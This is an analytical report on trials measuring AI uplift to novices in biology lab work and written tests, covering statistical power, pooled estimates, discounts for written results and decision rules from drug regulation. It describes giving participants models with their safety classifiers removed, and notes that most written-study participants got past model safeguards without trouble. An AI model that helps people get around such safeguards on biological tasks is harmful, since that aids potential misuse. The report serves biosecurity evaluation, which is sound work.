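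Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the control group. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours per person. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. OpenAI's participants had at most five hours for a written test.

Both groups could search the internet, watch videos and read forums, but they could not ask anyone for help. The organisers also blocked the control group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The control group therefore had less AI help than an ordinary person would have had in 2025, which should have made any uplift easier to see. The other group could use every model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5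 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, so the result mostly reflects models from the first half of 2025.

The five tasks represented the work of building a virus, but they used harmless materials and were not connected. Pipetting was a warm-up, and RNA quantification was an additional task at the end. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling DNA) and virus production. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out what to use. They did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, which a real attempt would also require.

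The staff who tested the samples knew participants only by code. Hong and colleagues registered the main endpoint before the trial, and the statistical plan before they learned which results belonged to which group. After the trial, they lowered the standard for success in virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They were still blinded when they did this, so they could not have chosen the standard to favour one group.

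### Nine completions

The primary endpoint was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The absolute uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of −9.9 to 6.9.

A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The estimate is also fragile, because two more completions in the group with models would have raised the relative uplift from 0.79 to 1.18.

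The results for the separate tasks mostly pointed the other way.

| Task | With models | Without | Relative uplift (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
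| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

Cell culture came closest to significance. One more success in the group with models would have lowered its p-value to about 0.04. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed a median of three attempts instead of four.

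The result for full attenders calls for caution for two reasons. First, people chose whether to keep coming after the randomisation, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. This probably matters little, because 13 people dropped out of one group and 12 out of the other. The bigger concern is that Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants without correcting for the number of tests. They decided this in advance because they considered each task a separate skill, and the choice is defensible when missing a real effect is worse than reporting a false one. But without the correction, p = 0.025 is good reason to suspect an effect and does not firmly establish one.

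The gap in virus production comes partly from the gap in cell culture, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 people with models went on to produce the virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 without (21%). The relative uplift at that stage is only about 1.2.

The group with models lost its lead when molecular cloning was included. Of the participants who produced the virus, four of the fourteen with models had also completed the cloning, compared with five of the nine in the control group. So more people in the group with models completed two of the core tasks, but slightly fewer completed all three.

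Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. The steps are far from independent, since the same people pass through them in order and a few persistent participants can raise the completion rate for a whole series. The result is therefore weaker evidence than getting 21 or more heads in 22 coin tosses, which has a chance of about 1 in 180,000. Hong and colleagues also analysed each task as a single progression, which gives a fairer summary than counting steps. In that analysis, the probability that access to models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

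### Two intervals that end at 2.62

Nine completions are very little evidence, so after the trial Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It uses each task's results to inform the estimates for the others, and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task of this kind, it estimates a relative uplift of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models help.

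This interval and the one for the primary endpoint coincidentally share an upper end of 2.62, so they are easy to confuse. The primary endpoint's confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is for completing all three core tasks. The credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, is for one typical task and depends on the assumptions of the pooled model.

The difference matters because gains on single tasks can compound. If models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, success at all three would rise 2.9-fold, so the upper limit of 2.62 for a single task is not an upper limit for a sequence of tasks. For the core sequence, the pooled model gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This interval is presumably the source of Active Site's summary that the uplift for an average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4.

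Pooling raised the ratio from an observed 0.79 to an estimated 1.32 because results on the other tasks were better. This is reasonable if models help with laboratory work in general, but less so if cloning was a specific obstacle that these models could not help people overcome, because success at cell culture would then be weak evidence of success at the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues chose among four versions of the statistical model by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. That is much better than choosing by the result each version gave, but they still designed the analysis after the trial.

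### Why 153 people were too few

Before the trial, the organisers used pilot simulations to estimate how many people would succeed at each core task.

| Core task | Assumed without models | Assumed with | Observed without | Observed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

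They predicted the control group's results in cell culture almost correctly but were far off on the other two tasks. They also expected models to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, and the reverse happened. Their figures implied about 45 completions of the full sequence across both groups, but the trial produced nine.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

people per group = (z for the limit + z for the power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

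Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The organisers wanted a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, so the z values are 1.64 and 1.28, and the square of their sum is about 8.6. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the term in square brackets is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436. The formula gives about 350 people per group, or 700 in all.

A slightly fuller version of the formula, given the organisers' assumptions, produces the same answer they reached, 75 participants per group. The table also applies this version to the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected from other people.

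| Expectation | Success without models | Success with models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial organisers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 120 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 280 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 390 |
| Observed control rate, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 |

The trial was large enough only under the organisers' assumptions. With the median forecast of 12% against 27%, it would have had about a 76% chance of a significant result, and with the superforecasters' figures the chance would have been much lower. The forecasts would have been a useful warning if they had come before the trial, and surveying a few dozen forecasters costs far less than running a laboratory trial. But Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute only in August 2025, when the trial was in its last weeks.

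Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, given the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a relative uplift of about 1.9) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a relative uplift of about 2.7). Those figures may be too high, because the trial used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the test in the original plan. Recalculating with Fisher's test gives roughly 23% and 57%. With five successes in the control group, 13 people with models would have had to finish for the result to be significant. With that test, detecting a doubling would take closer to 380 people per group than 350.

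The trial's result is informative despite its low power. If models had doubled the rate at which participants completed the whole sequence, the group with models would have had a lower completion rate than the control group only about 6% of the time. The trial is therefore moderate evidence against a doubling and strong evidence against the fivefold increases that would alarm almost anyone. It does very little to distinguish a true relative uplift of 0.8 from one of 1.5.

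Small absolute gains take even more participants to detect. A decision-maker who tolerates a gain of 3 percentage points, close to what Righetti's central values allow, would need about 1,400 people per group to detect a gain of that size from a base of 6.6%, and about 570 to detect a gain of 5 points. Showing that a harmless model stays below the tolerated gain takes similar numbers. If models added nothing, a trial would need about 1,440 people per group for a 90% chance that the upper end of its interval is below 3 points, and about 520 for 5 points.

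In a post for METR, Righetti, a senior author of the trial, put its cost at $1.9 million. That is about $12,000 per participant. At that rate a trial of 700 people would cost nearly $9 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because he says most of the costs are fixed. He considers skilled staff the bigger obstacle, because the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

A larger trial could also take longer. The organisers had to split their participants into morning and afternoon sessions to fit them into the laboratory, so recruiting several times as many people would require more laboratories or several rounds. Righetti counted four new frontier models released during the eight weeks of this trial alone.

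### A pilot with ten people

One response to these numbers is to stop testing for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. They attempted a harmless three-day procedure common in biological research.

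On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. The relative uplift was 3 and the absolute uplift was 40 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, one-sided p = 0.26). Given one success in the control group, the result would have been significant only if all five people with the model had succeeded. Even if the true success rates were 60% and 20%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 14% of the time.

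The results after a second attempt are harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that one more person succeeded in each group, which would bring the totals to four of five with the model and two of five without it, but they give the control group's total as three of five. Staff also helped stuck participants in both groups, so the pilot doesn't show how many would have succeeded alone.

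Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and the outcome is too difficult to measure. They would rather record in detail how participants use the model at each step, so that researchers learn how uplift happens. Their pilot gives some idea of what such a record could show. Nine of the ten people completed the first day's work, five of those nine failed on the second day, and the other four finished. In an early version of the study, participants used a model that could process video and audio, and they repeatedly got instructions from it to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

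Observations like these can help a developer see where a safeguard would matter, and can show whether an apparent gain came from the model's advice or from chance. But the case against significance testing is overstated. Trial organisers randomise because people differ, and a large enough sample averages those differences out. The Boston trial showed that organisers can measure laboratory success objectively, with blinded staff and a fixed standard. A record of mechanisms, however detailed, doesn't yield a figure that a decision-maker could compare with a tolerated uplift.

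Large trials produce this kind of record too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Boston participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found mistakes in the models' advice that the success rates could not have revealed.

### Getting more out of each participant

If 700 people are too many, organisers can choose an endpoint that more people reach. Active Site says its separate tasks and steps help in this way, because differences are easier to detect when success rates are nearer to 50%. This is true of relative uplift. With about 76 people per group and 80% power, a trial could detect a relative uplift of about 1.3 in cell culture, but the completion rate for the whole sequence would have to triple for the trial to detect the change.

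For absolute uplift, however, the smallest detectable gain is larger in cell culture (about 19 percentage points) than for the whole sequence (about 14), because random variation in a success rate is greatest near 50%. Even if the true gain in cell culture was the measured 13.6 points, the trial had roughly an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. A decision-maker who counts absolute gains therefore benefits less from an easier endpoint than the ratios suggest.

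Intermediate endpoints also have to be set correctly, which proved difficult in this trial. The organisers registered a halfway "milestone" for each task to capture partial progress. In virus production, they lowered the final standard but left the milestone unchanged. Ten people in each group reached the milestone, while 14 people with models and nine without met the final standard, so the milestone was harder to reach than the final standard for the group with models.

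The other case is a step in molecular cloning, in which participants had to choose the right materials. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several items, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used materials and a method in their last attempt that could have worked together. Twelve completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. The original coding may therefore have made the hands-on work look like a much bigger obstacle than it was, which matters for explaining why models did better in written tests than in the laboratory. Using this step as an endpoint would require recoding the control group in the same way.

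Longer trials would let more people finish. The median time to success in cell culture was 31 days with models and 45 without, so many participants had little time left for the work that depended on it. If extra months raised the control group's completion rate to 20%, detecting a doubling would take fewer than 90 people per group. But if models mainly make people faster, the control group will gradually catch up in a longer trial, and the gap in completions will shrink even though the models help just as much. Organisers of a long trial should record when people finish as well as whether they do. More people will also drop out, and they count as failures unless the organisers exclude them.

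Pooling several tasks is the easiest way to get a more precise estimate, because it requires no additional participants. In this trial, it narrowed the interval for the core sequence from an 11-fold range to about a 3.4-fold one. Organisers of a future trial could specify the pooled model in advance as the primary analysis, so that nobody could object that they chose it after the fact. They should still report the hardest task separately, because a pooled estimate can look low or high depending on how many easy tasks they included.

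Measuring participants' ability beforehand could also help. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success in cell culture, with the odds of success nearly doubling for each standard deviation increase in score. The estimated effect of having the models was about as large, with an odds ratio of about 1.8. The organisers gave this test only at the end, to 127 people. Giving it at the start would let them balance the groups by score and remove some of the variation that worried Romero-Severson and colleagues.

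None of these remedies works if the organisers again misjudge how many people will succeed, so they should first run a larger pilot with the control condition. Thirty participants would be enough to catch an error as large as the one in 2025. Two or fewer would finish about 68% of the time if the true completion rate were 6.6%, but only about 6% of the time if it were the assumed 18.8%. The pilot would delay the trial by another eight weeks.

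Recruiting in several rounds avoids much of that delay. After the first round, a statistician can count completions across both groups combined, without revealing how many came from each, and tell the organisers how many more people to recruit. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year, or even a continuous trial that new participants join as developers release new models. A continuous trial would build up a large control group. But its early members would have used an older internet, so testing each new model would still require recruiting some new controls at the same time.

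### What a repeat would have to detect

No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on novices' laboratory work. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave median estimates that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the control group's completion rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 710 people per group to detect a rise to 11%, and nearly 70,000 per group to detect a rise to 7%.

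These forecasts may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in cloning, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. If newer models had enabled all 14 people who produced the virus to complete the cloning too, the completion rate with models would have been 18%, almost three times the control group's rate and a gain of more than 11 percentage points. A trial the size of the 2025 one would have about a 70% chance of detecting that gain with the test in the original plan, and a lower chance with Fisher's exact test. For 90% power, it would need about 135 people in each group.

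## How far written tests stand in for laboratory work

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence about novices comes from written tests. In 2025 the two kinds of evidence gave different results. Novices in the Boston laboratory trial and in a study of written biology problems used much the same models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models made little measurable difference to how many people completed the laboratory work, but they more than tripled novices' accuracy on the written problems.

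### Eight sets of problems

In the written study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets. Most of these researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

| Problem set | Type of answer | Problems | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
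| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Choose one answer | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choose one answer | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Short written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
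| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Six linked parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through the shorter problems over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one of the longer tasks, with or without models. People working without models could search the internet but had to avoid AI summaries, while those with models could use several and compare the answers. The models had their ordinary safeguards, but about 90% of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

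The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a relative uplift of about 3.5× and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points. The headline therefore overstates the relative uplift by roughly a fifth. If the control group's accuracy was in fact 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to a relative uplift between 2.4× and 5.3× and an absolute uplift between 7 and 22 percentage points.

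The raw scores on individual tasks vary much more.

| Task | Without models | With models | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 23 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31 points |
| Best coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 points |

On another coding task, everyone in both groups scored zero. The adjusted 17% is lower than every raw score in the column for people with models, presumably because it describes a typical person on a typical problem rather than the average of all answers. A decision-maker with a 20-point threshold would reach opposite verdicts from the adjusted figures and from the raw scores on the virology and pathogen tests.

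Strict marking also affects the ratios, because on the tests with several correct statements an answer counted only if it was completely right. Someone guessing at random would succeed about 6% of the time on a list of four statements and 0.1% on a list of ten, so the control group's 5.1% in virology may have been little better than guessing. That is probably about three correct answers out of 60, and one more would have cut the relative uplift from 5.4 to about 4. People with models still did better when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, so the gain itself is real.

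The small number of participants is a more serious weakness. Ten people answered all the shorter questions, so the results are better evidence about those questions than about novices in general. Some participants had also tested language models or written prompts before, experience that an ordinary novice would lack.

### Experts, and models working alone

Novices with models scored higher than experts without them on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 41.3% and 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 32.5% to 25.3%. Part of the novices' lead may come from extra time, since they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

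In most of the study, novices using models would have done better to copy the best model's answers. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices using models. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models scored higher than the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%, although a few participants found that its questions had been posted online.

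### The exception

Long-Form Virology was the longest task and the only one of the eight sets on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave all participants the published paper on which the task was based. Participants therefore had to interpret a source they already had, and the control group could do this about as well as the group with models.

The result is weak evidence by itself. Only about 15 people did the task, and the instructions accidentally left out a section needed for three of the ten marking criteria on the last part, so the graders used the other seven. The scores were also mixed, with people using models ahead on the fourth part but behind on the second, third and fifth.

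Ho and Berg point out that the Virology Capabilities Test was designed to have questions that can't be answered by searching, so a control group limited to searching will do badly on it. Someone attempting a published laboratory procedure can find the paper, so the large uplift on unsearchable questions may overstate what a model adds for that person.

### The UK government's results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also found a large gain on a written task. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used models as for a group that used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute gives neither the number of participants nor the two success rates, so readers can't convert the odds ratio into relative or absolute uplift, and the possible values vary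 widely.

| Success without models, if it was | Success with models | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 | 7 points |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 points |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 points |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly true only if hardly anyone succeeded without them. The article also said the institute had tested this ability in a laboratory, but the institute scored protocols on a ten-point scale, on which anything below five lacked an essential component, and then checked selected AI-generated protocols in a laboratory. That check suggests that a high written score can correspond to a procedure that works, but it doesn't establish that the novices who wrote protocols could have carried them out.

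The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (physical work with chemicals or biological material) with a model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no sample sizes, success rates or control group results. Some novices in the Boston trial succeeded without a model, so the institute's statement is compatible with a large uplift or none. The institute said it aimed to release more of these results but appears not to have done so yet.

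### Whether the gap is real

Written studies report odds ratios and the laboratory trial mainly reports risk ratios, so part of the gap between their results could come from the choice of measure. Converting the Boston counts to odds ratios gives about 1.8 for cell culture, 1.7 for virus production, 0.8 for molecular cloning and 0.8 for all three. These are still much smaller than the written studies' odds ratios of 4.16 and 4.7.

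Chance could explain more of the gap between the two studies' estimates. The approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.9 to 3.4 in cell culture and 0.2 to 3.0 for all three tasks, while the interval in the written study starts at 2.63. The true effects could be closer together than the estimates suggest, but they would be equal only if both studies had unlucky results.

The participants also differed. Half of the Boston participants came from biological fields, and a model might add less for someone who already knows the vocabulary. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of models in cell culture depended on prior biology experience (p = 0.27), but a trial of that size could easily have missed a moderate difference.

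### Explanations for the gap

Many biologists would first suggest hands-on skill. A beginner still has to perform the movements a model describes, and Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. The Boston participants' ratings fit this view, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can demonstrate what text only describes.

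The results of the individual tasks fit less well with the idea that a lack of manual skill limited how much models helped. Hong and colleagues note that people traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, but more than half of the control group succeeded without one. Active Site concluded that models modestly helped with tasks involving tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. Models helped least with molecular cloning, where participants first had to analyse sequences and choose the right materials. A written test could cover that work. Lack of manual skill surely stopped some people, but it can't be the main reason that models failed to help with cloning.

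Novices may also fail to get information from a model that could provide it. The best evidence is that models working alone in the written study often outscored the people using them. In Boston, some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Yet heavier use did not clearly predict success in cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). This estimate is too imprecise to contradict the UK institute's finding that people who interacted more did better. In either study, any link might only reflect that persistent people both ask more questions and finish more tasks.

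Participants in the written study also used models poorly, yet their uplift was large. Poor use can therefore explain the gap between written and laboratory results only if getting good advice is harder in a laboratory. That is plausible, because a written test gives the novice a precise question in an expert's words, which the novice can copy into the model. In about 80% of cases, participants in the written study asked for direct answers to key questions. At a laboratory bench, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, decide which detail matters and describe it. No trial has measured how much this difference matters, but organisers could do so cheaply by giving some laboratory participants expert-written questions to ask.

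Novices may also follow wrong advice because they can't tell it is wrong. In the Boston trial, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for cloning. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were about equally likely to request the correct ones. In the written study, participants with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident, compared with about 35% in the control group.

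Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models' answers tended to score higher, although 83% of participants tried to check them. Trusting the model less is therefore not a general solution. A wrong answer in a test loses only the marks for that question, whereas in a laboratory it can ruin days of work and prevent a participant from reaching the next stage.

The explanation with the most direct support is that the endpoints differ in difficulty and kind. The headline written result is an average over separate problems, while the Boston trial's primary endpoint required success at three long tasks. A model that helps with many questions may not help with the task at which people fail. The laboratory control group also had useful published instructions and videos, whereas question writers had tried to make searching useless for the hardest written questions. In cell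 culture, 55% of people succeeded without a model, so even a perfect model could have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8.

Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since the largest gain in the written study came on a five-hour coding task and the UK institute found a large gain in protocol writing. The lack of uplift in Long-Form Virology is consistent with the idea that uplift depends on how much the control group could find for itself, but that evidence comes from one flawed task. No trial has randomly varied any of these four factors, so researchers can show that each is plausible but not how much of the gap it explains.

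### Biases in both directions

Even a perfect laboratory trial would differ from a real attempt. The Boston organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, especially the cloning, and participants did not have to raise money or avoid attention. These conditions make success more common in both groups than it would be outside the trial.

Supplying materials can make a trial overstate absolute uplift and understate relative uplift at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises laboratory success from 6.6% to 13.2% among people who have everything they need, but only one in five people could obtain it by themselves. If people had to do so, success would fall to 1.3% without the model and 2.6% with it. The absolute uplift would drop from 6.6 to 1.3 points, but the relative uplift would still be 2. If the model also doubled the share of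 people who could obtain what they needed, success with the model would be 5.3%, and the relative uplift would be 4.

Other features of the Boston study probably make the measured uplift too small. Participants were not allowed to study at home and had only brief training in using the models, which they accessed as ordinary chatbots. A real attacker could also continue for much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate the worst case, because people could connect models to specialised biology tools or laboratory automation.

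Stronger motivation could raise or lower uplift. Both studies paid participants by the hour, and those doing the shorter written problems got nothing extra for a correct answer. A committed attacker would probably try harder, but would do so with or without a model. The extra effort increases uplift only if it goes into something the model makes more productive, such as checking answers or asking better questions. If it goes into reading and practice, it may help people without the model just as much.

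Written studies share most of these limits and leave out the physical work. They are therefore likely to overstate how much a model helps with a laboratory attempt, but they could understate it if the model helps mainly by correcting mistakes as they happen. The UK institute reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions, but participants who only write a plan have no failed experiment to ask about.

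### The sceptics' two objections

In June 2025, before either result was public, Ho and Berg examined whether developers' tests addressed two major objections from the people most sceptical that AI could enable biological weapons. One is that weapons work depends on "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire only through practice, which written tests can't measure. The other is that weapons work depends on well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire without being noticed. Developers' tests covered this second obstacle marginally at best.

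They reply that the first objection may overstate the importance of physical skill. Expert virologists rate it as important, but not clearly more so than other obstacles. Much tacit knowledge, such as knowing what usually goes wrong, is not physical, and a good written test can measure some of it. The later result in cell culture supports this reply, since many novices learned the necessary skill in a few weeks without a teacher.

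On infrastructure, they say people concerned about the risk could answer that many people already have access to a laboratory, or that an attacker may not need a sophisticated one. The Boston trial doesn't help settle this dispute because it gave everyone a laboratory. The dispute is also about how many people could make an attempt, so a decision-maker can account for it in the estimate of expected harm instead of the estimate of uplift.

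Ho and Berg concluded that the sceptics had a valid point but had not ruled out the danger, and they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They also pointed out that a model that does badly on written tests probably adds little risk, while one that does well may or may not add much. The 2025 results fit that view. A small gain on written tests is therefore more informative than a large one, but frontier models now do so well on most of these tests that developers rarely get the reassuring result.

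### What a discount would need

A decision-maker might still want a rule for converting a gain on written tests into an expected gain in the laboratory. Anthropic did without one by applying a threshold meant for real-world trials to written plans, which is cautious only if written tests overstate uplift. A discount would allow for the overstatement explicitly, but calculating one from the existing results shows that they do little to settle how large it should be.

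The written study found a relative uplift of about 3.5, and the pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task in Boston was 1.42. Three reasonable formulas fit this pair of 2025 results exactly but would predict different laboratory uplifts for a new model with a written uplift of 10.

| How the discount works | Discount implied by the 2025 results | Predicted laboratory uplift for the new model |
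|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed share of the ratio | 41% | 4.1 |
| Keep a fixed share of the gain above 1 | 17% | 2.5 |
| Keep a fixed share of the logarithm of the ratio | 28% | 1.9 |

The formula in the top row is implausible because it predicts that a model with no effect on written tests would cut laboratory success by more than half. The data don't favour either of the other two formulas, and a threshold at a doubling would fall between their predictions. The laboratory estimate is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the share in the last row could be anywhere from below zero to 77%.

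Calculating the discount from absolute uplift gives even stranger results. Models added about 12 points on written tests and 13.6 points in cell culture, so that task would need no discount. For the three core tasks together, the measured difference was −1.4 points, so the discount would have to be larger than the written gain.

A usable discount would require pairs of trials on the same procedure, with similar novices, the same models and the same rules for the control group. Organisers could score each participant's written plan, then have the participant carry out the procedure. This would show whether people with better plans succeed more often, and whether the model's effect on plans predicts its effect on the work. Both are necessary because careful people may write better plans and also work more carefully, so people with better plans could succeed more often even if a model that improves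 plans changes nothing in the laboratory. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they judge a drug by a blood test instead of by survival.

The pairs would also have to cover several models, some much better than others, because a single pair gives only one point, which many different curves could fit. Ten trials at the Boston trial's cost would come to $19 million. If all ten were as precise as the Boston trial and measured the same true effect, they would narrow the logarithmic share only to between about 12% and 44%, ignoring any uncertainty in the written results.

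The result would be a discount to apply to written-test results when predicting laboratory performance. A decision-maker would need a second discount to get from laboratory performance to actual harm. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected imply a value for the second, but nobody can check it against outcomes, while researchers could at least test the first.

Evaluators who discount written test results to estimate laboratory uplift would have to keep testing the discount. If newer models ask novices for missing details, interpret photographs reliably and make fewer mistakes with sequences, novices will be able to use more of the models' information in the laboratory. A discount measured with 2025 models would then be too large, and applying it to newer models would produce false negatives.

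## Decision rules when the evidence is uncertain

Even after a decision-maker has chosen an endpoint, a tolerated uplift, whether to state it as a ratio or a difference, and a discount for written tests, the trial will still give a range of possible uplifts. The tolerated uplift often lies inside that range, so the decision-maker also needs a rule for turning the range into a verdict. Five rules can give opposite verdicts on the same data, largely because they put the burden of proof on different people.

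| Rule | The model counts as crossing the line if | Burden of proof | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | p < 5% for any uplift above zero | On those who think the model is dangerous | False negatives in small trials |
| Best estimate | Estimated uplift > tolerated uplift | On neither side | Either error, if the true uplift is near the line |
| Rule-out test | Upper end of the interval ≥ tolerated uplift | On those who think the model is safe | False positives in small trials |
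| Two lines | Result > upper line (a result between the lines leads to precautions or more testing) | Depends on what happens between the lines | Long periods without a verdict |
| Cost | Probability that uplift > tolerated uplift is above C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN) | Depends on the costs of the two errors | Either error, if the costs or starting assumptions are wrong |

In the cost rule, C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative.

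The best-estimate rule is the easiest to apply, but it gives an estimate from 20 people the same weight as one from 2,000. If a model's true uplift were 2.5× and the tolerated uplift were 2×, a trial the size of the 2025 laboratory trial would produce an estimate below 2× about a third of the time. With ten times as many participants, this would happen about 8% of the time.

### The rule-out test in medicine

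Medical researchers use a version of the rule-out test called a non-inferiority comparison. A company whose new drug is easier to take than the existing one may only need to show that the new drug isn't much less effective. Before the trial, the company fixes a margin, the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept. The drug passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss of benefit falls below that margin.

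The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is still a draft, applies the same method to side effects. The company has to show that a drug doesn't cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. An uplift trial has the same structure, with a novice's success in place of the adverse reaction:

the model passes if the upper end of the 95% interval < tolerated uplift

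A model whose true uplift was exactly at the limit would pass by luck 2.5% of the time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this method for diabetes drugs. From 2008, it recommended that companies compare the rate of heart attacks and similar events with and without a new drug. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company usually had to run a large trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. A drug with an estimated ratio of 1.0 and an upper end of 1.5 could therefore go on sale while the company collected more data.

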